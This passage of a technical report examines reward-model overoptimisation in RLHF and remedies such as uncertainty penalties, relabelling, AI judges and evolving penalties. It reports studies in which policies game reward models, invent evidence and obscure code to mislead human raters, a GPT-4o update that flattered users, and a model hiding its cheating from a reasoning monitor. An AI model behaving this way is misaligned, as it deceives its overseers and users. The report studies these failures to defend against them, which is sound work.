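2. A rule-based checker picks out a solution with the correct final answer.
3. Another language model rewrites that solution so that it reaches a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that the answer is wrong.
4. The policy trains on the scores, and the reward model trains to score the correct solution above the altered one.

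The checker rejects many correct solutions because it can't parse their format. In a test, it accepted only 63% of the correct solutions, but 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct. This makes it a poor reward on its own but a reliable source of positive examples.

With these updates, the average training reward stayed near 0.5, and MATH500 accuracy rose to 58.1%. The reward model's accuracy on VerifyBench, a fixed test of judging maths answers, stayed near 89.7% during training. The version that the policy exploited had scored 89.4%, so the benchmark gave almost no indication of which reward model would last.

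These results come from mathematics with checkable answers, where software can supply nearly perfect corrections at every step. Human raters can't do this for advice or essays. The updated model averaged only 0.54 points more than the rule-based checker used alone as the reward, so most of the benefit may come from access to the checker. The fixed baseline had a small KL penalty but no uncertainty penalty, so the results don't show how long a conservative ensemble would have lasted.

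Updating a reward model can also fail in video generation. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model that makes a video by gradually removing noise. Their reward model scored the partly finished videos in the generator's internal representation. With a fixed reward model and nothing else to restrain training, the videos began to blur at about training step 15 and had collapsed by step 100.

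Continuing to train the generator on real videos slowed the damage. Over 1,000 steps, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while a measure of motion fell from 68 to 28 and image quality dropped slightly. The generator had moved towards nearly still videos, which the fixed reward model scored above real ones.

Su and colleagues then retrained the reward model on the generator's latest videos, which delayed the failure but did not prevent it. The motion score first rose to between 84 and 90 but later fell below 20, by step 450 at the higher of two learning rates and by step 750 at the lower.

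Their full method, CORE, adds two restraints. The generator gets no extra reward for scoring higher than a real video made for the same prompt, and a separate penalty keeps its internal features close to those of the real video. The reward model also learns to rank good real videos above poor ones, so it can't succeed just by telling real videos from generated ones. At step 600, the motion score was 87 and the average quality score was 84.1, up from 81.4 before training.

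This is weaker evidence of durability than 600 steps suggests. By the paper's schedule, only the reward model was learning in about 300 of those steps, so the generator had received about 300 updates. At the same learning rate, the version without restraints collapsed somewhere between 200 and 550 generator updates. The paper also gives two motion scores, 54 and 67, for its fixed-reward run at step 500, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

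CORE used no new human judgements either. Its updates treat every generated video as worse than the preferred real one, much as Bukharin and colleagues marked their adversary's responses as rejected. This assumption becomes wrong once a generated video is better than the real one. Having people relabel the videos would avoid the assumption, but they couldn't supply labels after every update.

### When a small KL divergence gives no protection

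KL distance is a sensible measure of durability only if a policy that stays close to its starting point can't do much damage. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this assumption fails when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Heavy-tailed means that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t, so very large errors, though rare, are still too likely for the assumption to hold.

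Suppose that the starting policy's responses score above x with probability 1/x³, entirely because of errors. One response in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses 0.1% of the time raises its average score by at least 1, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only about 0.013 nats. If it instead produces responses that score above a million, and does so one time in a million, the average still rises by at least 1, but the divergence is only about 0.00003 nats. Almost all its responses are the same as before, so true reward doesn't improve.

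If the probability of a score above x were instead e^(−x), which is a light-tailed distribution, the same gain would require about 1 nat at either threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, weakening the KL penalty lets true reward grow without limit, provided that true reward has no upper limit.

A worst-case ensemble makes heavy-tailed errors harder to exploit but doesn't remove the problem. Even if five members had independent heavy-tailed errors, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of scoring a response above 1,000, a policy could make 0.1% of its responses score above 1,000 on all five with a KL divergence of only about 0.1 nats from the original policy. Capping the reward prevents this failure but also hides real differences between responses above the cap.

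Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for ordinary Llama 2 responses were roughly normally distributed, and so light-tailed. They also searched for text that this model overrated. The best example they found scored 1.9 points above the Llama average, but Llama was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from Llama and raise the average score by about 0.02.

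Current reward models may therefore avoid this extreme failure, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible text. Ordinary overoptimisation can still occur with light tails, because real errors probably depend on true reward. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which a reward model makes errors only on middling responses. The highest scores then go to overrated middling responses instead of better ones. They suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall.

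### Whether repairs survive new attacks

Few experiments on language models continue after a repair appears to work, but there has been a longer test in the board game Go. Researchers had found that KataGo, a program much stronger than any human player, loses to an odd strategy that leads it to build a loop of stones, which the opponent then captures. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to remove this weakness through training.

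One method of defending the Go program KataGo resembles rounds of relabelling. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained partly on games against the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against a frozen copy of the improved KataGo. When searching 256 positions per move, each new version of KataGo beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games.

The final attacker, which had used 26% as much computing as KataGo's defence, still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker from an early version that had never played the intermediate defenders. It used less than 5% of the defender's computing and won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move.

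The defence gave some protection, since the new attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. But KataGo learned to handle only particular versions of the loop. Small changes to the stones inside the loop made the strategy work again, although human players cope with such changes easily. A program with a different network architecture lost 78% of games to a version of the attack that the researchers had adapted for that program.

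In each round of RLHF, the policy trains against a fixed reward model, just as each Go attacker trained against a frozen opponent. A Go program ought to be easier to defend than a reward model, because every game has a clear winner and the rules limit each move, while preference labels are noisy and a response can contain almost any text.

A Go attacker is trained only to win, while an RLHF policy starts from reasonable behaviour and usually incurs a KL penalty for departing from it. Making exploitation harder may be enough if the planned run stops before the policy finds the next weakness. The reward model also doesn't need to withstand every future attack if engineers stop using it after the run.

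The Go result therefore does not reliably predict how many RLHF rounds will fail, but it is a good reason to retest a repaired reward model before reusing it. With a longer run, a weaker KL penalty or a stronger policy, training can find a weakness that was previously too hard to exploit. Retesting with the policy that exposed the old errors would only show that the reward model now rejects them. For example, Bukharin and colleagues' attack stopped working after two rounds of adversarial training, but a newly designed attack would be a harder test of that repair.

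### Errors that raters repeat

Every repair described so far depends on someone or something recognising a bad response. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when people can't. Its policies answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and wrote programs. Raters had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

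For the questions, the team trained one reward model on earlier human judgements of similar answers and another on general chat preferences. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They instead rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with two or three. People then judged responses from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

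After training, people approved of the responses more often, but the responses were hardly more correct. Each cell lists the figure from before training, then the figure from after.

| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, earlier judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
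| Programs, simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The policies had learned to make mistakes harder to see. When answering questions, they picked out or invented supporting evidence and argued consistently for false answers. Their programs became harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people usually check for, but still failed less obvious tests. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that works almost perfectly on models that researchers have deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these policies.

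If these raters supplied the next round of preference labels, many of the labels would teach the reward model to favour convincing wrong answers. Collecting more votes could make this worse, because once most raters fall for an error, a larger panel is more likely to approve it. If raters vote independently and every wrong answer has the same chance of approval, a majority of five would approve about 33% of wrong answers at the first rate in the table (41.0%) and about 77% at the second (65.1%).

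Wen and colleagues did not retrain their reward models on these judgements, so they did not measure how fast the error would grow. An uncertainty penalty would probably not stop that growth either, because every member of an ensemble can learn the same label error.

A related problem reached ChatGPT users in April 2025, when OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered them and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gave its early assessment that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

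The usual checks did not catch the problem. Automated tests of behaviour looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

Ratings and trials both measured whether users liked the responses, and both did so over a short period, so the trials could easily confirm an error in the ratings. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused "too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A user may like being told that a bad plan is brilliant and regret it a month later. Collecting more ratings right after each response would not reveal that regret.

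The case doesn't isolate the effect of relabelling, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI also didn't publish the reward signals' weights or describe repeated rounds of reward-model training. The case does show that new feedback from users can make a policy worse even when the people collecting it can see the policy's latest responses.

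### Better-informed raters

Arguably, these failures show the limits of hurried or poorly informed raters, not of relabelling. Careful people can often find the right answer. In the question-answering data that Wen and colleagues used, three to five people without a time limit had established the correct answers. Labels of that quality could correct a persuasive mistake instead of reinforcing it.

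Some recent evidence supports this reply. Hong and colleagues tested several open reward models that score a maths solution without seeing the correct answer. On VerifyBench, these models judged only 47 to 53% of solutions correctly, even at 8 billion parameters. A general-purpose Qwen 3 model with 4 billion parameters reached 94% when it could see the correct answer. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of seeing the answer, because the reward models were trained to compare responses rather than mark them right or wrong.

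The GPT-4o case supports the same conclusion. The expert testers, who knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave, noticed a problem that the user trials had missed. But they did not identify it as flattery, and their complaint was too vague to correct a reward model directly. OpenAI has since said that it will let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trial results are good.

Giving raters extra time and tools isn't always enough. Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models for the questions on judgments made without a time limit, but after a policy was trained against it, hurried raters approved wrong answers more often, by 24 points. Raters who judged programs could run them and write their own tests, but they were still misled more often after training than before. Better information doesn't make a fixed reward model durable either. In Hong and colleagues' experiment,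 the policy learned to exploit a reward model that had access to the correct answer to every problem.

Models can also learn to game the tools that help raters. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which an AI monitor read a model's written reasoning on coding tasks. The monitor caught more cheating than one that saw only the model's actions. But once training used the monitor's verdicts, the model could learn to keep cheating while leaving its intentions out of its written reasoning.

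This suggests using some of the best judgements for retraining, because a reward model can't learn to reject a persuasive mistake without labels that identify it. The rest should be kept for evaluation and come from people or tools that never influence the reward, so the policy hasn't been trained against them. If the policy's win rate keeps rising with ordinary raters but falls with these independent judges, true reward has probably already started to fall.

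## Combining the two and deciding between them

An uncertainty penalty does not correct the reward model's errors, and relabelling corrects them only after the policy has begun to produce bad responses. Engineers can combine the two, using a penalty to limit the damage within a round and new labels to correct the reward model between rounds. But if the penalty is strong enough to stop the policy from producing unfamiliar responses, raters will not get to label those responses.

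### A penalty within rounds, labels between them

The simplest combination adds an ensemble to the relabelling loop:

1. Train the ensemble on all the labels collected so far.
2. Restart from the supervised policy and train on the penalised reward, with a small KL penalty.
3. Sample several responses to each prompt, some of them from a policy with a weaker penalty or none.
4. Send raters the pairs on which the ensemble disagrees most, plus a share of random pairs.
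5. Add the new labels, retrain the ensemble and check the penalty's weight before the next round.

Wolf and colleagues tried a similar combination, applying a worst-case objective across rounds, and it showed no clear advantage over pooling the labels.

Responses A, B and C from the invented example show why step 3 matters. Suppose the starting policy gives each response the same probability and the KL weight is 0.2. A fully trained policy then produces each response with probability proportional to e^(penalised score / 0.2). The table shows how often each would appear among 2,000 responses if the penalty is the spread multiplied by a weight.

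| Penalty weight | A (true reward 1.0) | B (true reward 0.2) | C (true reward 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 1,767 | 145 |
| 1 | 1,207 | 732 | 60 |
| 2 | 1,961 | 36 | 3 |

A weight of 2 almost eliminates B, as intended. But it also leaves only three copies of C, the best response, so raters will probably never see one. Selecting uncertain pairs for labelling doesn't help if the pool contains almost no uncertain responses. The reward model then stays uncertain about C, and the next round penalises C just as heavily.

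### How the penalty should fall

The penalty should shrink as labels reduce the uncertainty, not on a fixed timetable. With the last-layer estimate, uncertainty about a common feature is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labelled responses that have it. If raters label sixteen times as many responses like C, C's spread drops from 0.8 to 0.2. If the labels also correct C's estimate to 1.4, its penalised score with the weight still at 2 is 1.0, compared with 0.8 for A, and training favours C.

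The theory in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* supports keeping the weight on uncertainty roughly constant as labels accumulate. In its guarantee for fixed data, the weight depends on the number of features, the range of rewards and the required confidence. The number of labels affects the penalty only by changing the uncertainty. The paper doesn't test any schedule for lowering the weight.

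A variance penalty with a constant weight shrinks faster than the error it guards against as labels are added. Sixteen times as many labels cut the typical error to a quarter but the variance to a sixteenth, so engineers would have to quadruple the weight to keep the penalty in proportion to the error. Subtracting the standard deviation instead avoids this adjustment.

Real ensembles don't follow the square-root rule exactly, so engineers should repeat the earlier check of the weight against raters' choices each round, and lower the weight if raters usually overrule the penalty. They shouldn't lower it just because another batch has arrived, since that batch may not contain any responses like those the penalty blocks.

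The deployed policy also needs a stronger uncertainty penalty than a policy that only generates responses for labelling. If the labelling policy produces a bad response, the team pays for one label and learns from it. This is a good reason to use separate policies.

### One policy to exploit and another to explore

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* divides the work between two policies. In each round, the main policy maximises the score from a reward model trained on all the labels so far, minus a KL penalty. The second policy, which the paper calls the enhancer, serves only to make the new labels more informative. Each policy gives one response to every prompt, raters compare the two responses, and the new labels are added to the old ones.

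If the existing labels already cover good responses well, the starting policy can serve as the enhancer. Otherwise the enhancer searches for responses whose difference from the main policy's responses is as uncertain as possible. To keep those responses from becoming nonsensical, the enhancer's KL divergence from the main policy, multiplied by the KL weight, must not exceed the uncertainty it explores.

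The paper proves that, with this active form of exploration, the first dataset needn't cover good responses at all. The number of labels required grows with d²/ε², where d is the number of features that determine the reward and ε is the permitted shortfall from the best policy. Halving the shortfall therefore takes about four times as many labels. The proof assumes the reward is linear in known features. It guarantees a good policy in at least one round, not necessarily the last, so the algorithm ends by using a validation set to choose among the saved policies.

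Large neural networks have no exact formula for the uncertainty that the enhancer should maximise, so developers use rough substitutes. Anthropic compared responses from different stages of training, and Meta varied the sampling temperature for Llama 2. Another option is to use the main policy's best of n responses, which keeps the enhancer within 1.2 nats of the main policy when n = 8. But best-of-n picks whatever the reward model scores highly, which in the invented example is usually B, so it is a weak way to find a good response that the reward model underrates.

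The main experiment used a 3-billion-parameter policy and a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model. Ordinary DPO trained on 77,000 comparisons collected in advance. The iterative method started with 25,000 and added 52,000 over three rounds, so both had the same total. The iterative method reached a gold reward of 2.67, compared with 2.15 for DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, the iterative policy's response won on 42 of 100 prompts, lost on 13 and tied on the rest.

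Most of that gain may not have come from the new labels. A third method also sampled fresh responses in several steps, but a fixed proxy reward model labelled them, with no further gold labels. It scored 2.59, achieving 0.44 points of the 0.52-point improvement over DPO. The experiment also used the starting policy as the enhancer, so it provides little evidence about active exploration.

In a larger test with a 7-billion-parameter policy and best-of-8 as the enhancer, the final policy beat a GPT-4 preview model 30.5% of the time, but only 24.2% after adjustment for length. The paper suggests the gold reward model may have favoured longer responses. If so, the policy learned this preference from the new rounds of labels, which did not correct it.

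The main policy in these experiments had no uncertainty penalty. The paper reserves that penalty for its method for fixed data, and adding it to the main policy alone would complete the combination. For teams that use DPO, the paper derives a loss that includes the penalty:

−log σ(τ × [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))] + u(y⁺) − u(y⁻))

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ the starting policy, τ the KL weight and u the penalty on each response. If the preferred response has a penalty 0.2 higher than the other's and τ is 0.1, a log-ratio gap smaller by 2 fits the label equally well. The policy's odds of giving the preferred response rather than the other are then about 7.4 times lower than they would be with equal penalties. The paper's experiments don't include this loss.

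### Buying a judgement instead of applying a penalty

When the reward model is uncertain, engineers can ask a better judge instead of lowering the score. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, do this during policy training. Their reward model reads two responses together and predicts the gap between their rewards. It also computes an uncertainty u from its last-layer features. The lowest possible value of u is 1, and it rises for pairs unlike the training data. The routing rule is

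gap used in training = the reward model's gap if u ≤ threshold, or the judge's verdict if u > threshold

The judge is DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. Its verdict counts as a reward gap of 2 for a win, 0 for a tie and −2 for a loss. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2 means an 88% chance of winning.

The policy generates four responses to each prompt, and each response's reward is its average gap against the other three. Suppose the reward model gives one response gaps of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9, for an average of 0.6. If the third gap is uncertain and the judge decides against the response, −2 replaces the 0.9 and the average falls to about −0.37. Training then discourages the response instead of encouraging it.

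Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy with three thresholds. For comparison, they also sent the judge about the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table gives win rates on two chat benchmarks, with the AlpacaEval figures adjusted for length.

| Share of pairs judged | Arena-Hard, uncertain pairs | Arena-Hard, random pairs | AlpacaEval, uncertain pairs | AlpacaEval, random pairs |
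|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 28.1% | 25.40% | 25.40% |
| About 6.5% | 28.9% | 26.5% | 26.28% | 25.70% |
| About 9% | 28.9% | 27.7% | 26.34% | 25.14% |
| About 18% | 29.8% | 28.5% | 26.45% | 25.98% |

Routing by uncertainty did better than random routing in all six comparisons, but the gains were small. The Arena-Hard scores have a margin of error of about 2 points, so even the best result may not be a real improvement over no routing. On a third benchmark, MT-Bench, routing the smallest share at random tied for the best score with routing the largest share by uncertainty.

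The effect is clearer in tests of the reward model alone. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to expose biases towards style, the reward model was right 44.9% of the time and the judge 78.9%. When the judge decided the most uncertain 44% of all RM-Bench pairs, accuracy on the hardest part rose to 65.3%, which is about 60% of the gap between the reward model and the judge. Sending the judge a random selection of the same size closed about 42% of the gap. Selecting by uncertainty helped, but the reward model was confident in many of its errors, so those pairs were never sent to the judge.

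The routed runs made between 7,668 and 21,363 calls to the judge. At the AI label price in the earlier budget, that would cost about $80 to $220, though long reasoning may cost more. Human raters couldn't replace the judge during training, because even 7,668 comparisons would take 639 hours at five minutes each, and the policy would have to wait for raters after each of its 76 batches.

Routing avoids the conflict between penalties and exploration, because an unfamiliar response can earn a high reward immediately if the judge prefers it. But the judge's verdicts don't change the reward model, so a similar pair later in training needs another call to the judge. Xu and colleagues suggest adding the judged pairs to the reward model's training data, which would turn routing into relabelling. They also suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to people. Before relying on a judge, engineers should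 use audit labels to check that it is more accurate than the reward model on the uncertain pairs in particular.

### Penalties written during training

Confident errors require a penalty that doesn't depend on uncertainty. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, have a language model look for such errors while the policy trains. Their method, Dynalize, repeats these steps:

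1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their reward-model scores.
2. It looks for bad habits in responses that scored above the average for their prompt, and describes any new one as a penalty. The habit must appear for at least two prompts.
3. A second check rejects the proposal if an existing penalty already covers the habit. At most one new penalty takes effect at a time.
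4. A smaller model checks every new response against all the active penalties.
5. The program removes a penalty once the policy's sampled responses no longer trigger it.

The reward is

reward-model score − 0.5 × (number of penalties triggered)

A response that triggers three penalties must score 1.5 points higher to earn the same reward as one that triggers none. The proposals run in the background, so training doesn't have to stop for them.

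Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen policy for 200 steps on two tasks. In the first, it replied to patients as a counsellor, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' annotations. In the second, it wrote short stories. Separate benchmarks measured quality, on a scale of 1 to 6 for counselling and 0 to 100 for writing.

| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | Step 200 |
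|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Writing, evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". With evolving penalties, the "Okay" habit grew just as fast until a penalty targeted it. The method can't prevent an exploit, because the exploit has to appear in several responses before it can be penalised. Even with the penalties, quality declined a little after its peak.

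Language models judged all of these results. The main judge for counselling was the same model that proposed the penalties, although two others confirmed the advantage. The score for natural, unformulaic replies improved most, rising from 2.52 to 3.66 late in training, while clinical accuracy rose only from 3.54 to 3.73. Many of the penalties target formulaic style, so the benchmark may overstate how broad the improvement was. The study also doesn't compare the method with an uncertainty penalty.

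Baldo and colleagues tested whether retraining could fix the reward model instead. They built about 15,000 new pairs from the exploits they had found and added them to the original 30,000 or so. The policy exploited the new reward model too, mostly in different ways, and accuracy on the test set barely changed (78.5% before and 78.6% after). This is evidence against relying on a single repair, but it isn't a fair test of relabelling because no person compared the new pairs. The program marked a response as preferred if it triggered no penalties and the old reward model scored it highly, so the old model's other errors could carry over.

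Evolving penalties can also interfere with relabelling. Once a penalty suppresses a habit, few examples of it reach raters, and the reward model never learns whether people dislike it. Engineers should save some of the flagged responses and have people compare them with unflagged ones. People should also approve the penalties themselves. One counselling penalty applies to a hedge before an observation, which could be what a patient needs if the model is unsure. The counselling run produced only 20 penalties, so reviewing them all would take little time.

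Human involvement matters more if language models supply the labels, the penalties and the evaluation. In their survey, Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can settle on shared shortcuts when no outside preferences correct them. They cite URPO, a method in which self-generated rewards alone often failed to produce a reliable evaluator.

### Choosing a design

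The choice depends on five questions, which engineers can mostly answer with an audit and a labelling schedule. The first is how good the raters are, because neither remedy works if they label bad responses as good.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can raters judge the policy's outputs? | Use their labels to correct the reward model. | Give raters more time, sources or expertise before buying more labels. Keep training short until then. |
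| Can enough new labels arrive before the next training run? | Plan rounds of relabelling. | Run the static conservative pipeline. Route uncertain pairs to an AI judge if it agrees with trusted raters. |
| Does uncertainty predict the errors? | Penalise it in training, and use it to choose some of the pairs to label. | Don't rely on an uncertainty penalty. Use random labels, searches for errors and penalties that people have approved. |
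| Could risky outputs do harm before anyone checks them? | Show exploratory outputs only to raters, and keep a strong penalty on any version that users will meet. | Explore more freely, with a weaker penalty. |
| Must the policy move far from its starting point? | Expect to need several rounds, because the first labels will stop covering its outputs. | One round with a penalty and an early stop may be enough. |

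If a team needs to move the policy a long way but has no new labels, it should accept a smaller improvement, because a heavier uncertainty penalty can't replace the missing information.

#### A medical advice model with few expert raters

Suppose a hospital group is training a model to answer patients' questions. It has an old set of comparisons and six doctors who can each spend four hours a week on labelling. A careful comparison takes 15 minutes, so the doctors can label 96 a week. An audit of 369 comparisons would take nearly four weeks and cost about $37,000 at $100 per comparison. A batch of 2,000 labels would take 21 weeks.

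The doctors can judge most answers, but they may not agree with each other. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists rating language-model responses agreed poorly, even with a shared and calibrated rubric. The team should therefore have two doctors label some of the same pairs and settle their guidelines before training starts.

Suppose the audit finds that wrong pairs have a larger spread than right ones 65% of the time, well above what chance would explain. The policy already gives accurate answers and only needs to become clearer, so it doesn't have to move far. A bad answer could injure a patient. All of this favours the static conservative pipeline, with one training run, a strong uncertainty penalty, a KL penalty and an early stop based on the doctors' blind comparisons.

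The weekly labels are still useful. Each week, the team could use 48 for responses that the penalty blocks, sampled from a less restricted policy that patients can't access, and 24 for random pairs. It would reserve the other 24 for evaluation. After 21 weeks, it would have about 1,500 new labels for retraining and could decide whether to relax the penalty.

If the audit had found no link between uncertainty and errors, the penalty would offer little protection. The team would then do better to keep the policy very close to its starting point and write explicit penalties for the faults the doctors found.

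#### A general chat model with weekly labels

Now suppose a company is training a general chat model and receives 5,000 labels a week from ordinary raters. They can judge tone and usefulness, but not long programs or obscure facts, so the company sends prompts that call for those to specialists or automatic checkers. Only raters see the experimental responses. The company wants a large change in how the model writes, so the policy's responses will become very different from the ones first labelled.

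Suppose the audit finds a larger spread on wrong pairs only 54% of the time, which could easily be luck. The company should then run weekly rounds with pooled labels and a KL penalty, and leave out the uncertainty penalty for now. It could use 4,000 labels for random pairs from the current policy and 500 for comparisons with the starting policy. It could use the last 500 to test whether labelling uncertain pairs improves the reward model more than labelling random ones. If so, it can use more of its labels on uncertain pairs.

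If a full policy run takes ten days, the company should group labels into two-week rounds so that raters compare responses from the latest policy. Penalties that are updated during the run can limit a new behaviour, as long as the company saves examples of it for the next batch of labels.

The company also needs a small group of better-informed reviewers whose judgements are never used in training. If ordinary raters prefer each new version to the last but the reviewers find that the model increasingly flatters users, the company should pause the rounds, return to the last version the reviewers preferred, and change the instructions or the raters before buying more labels.
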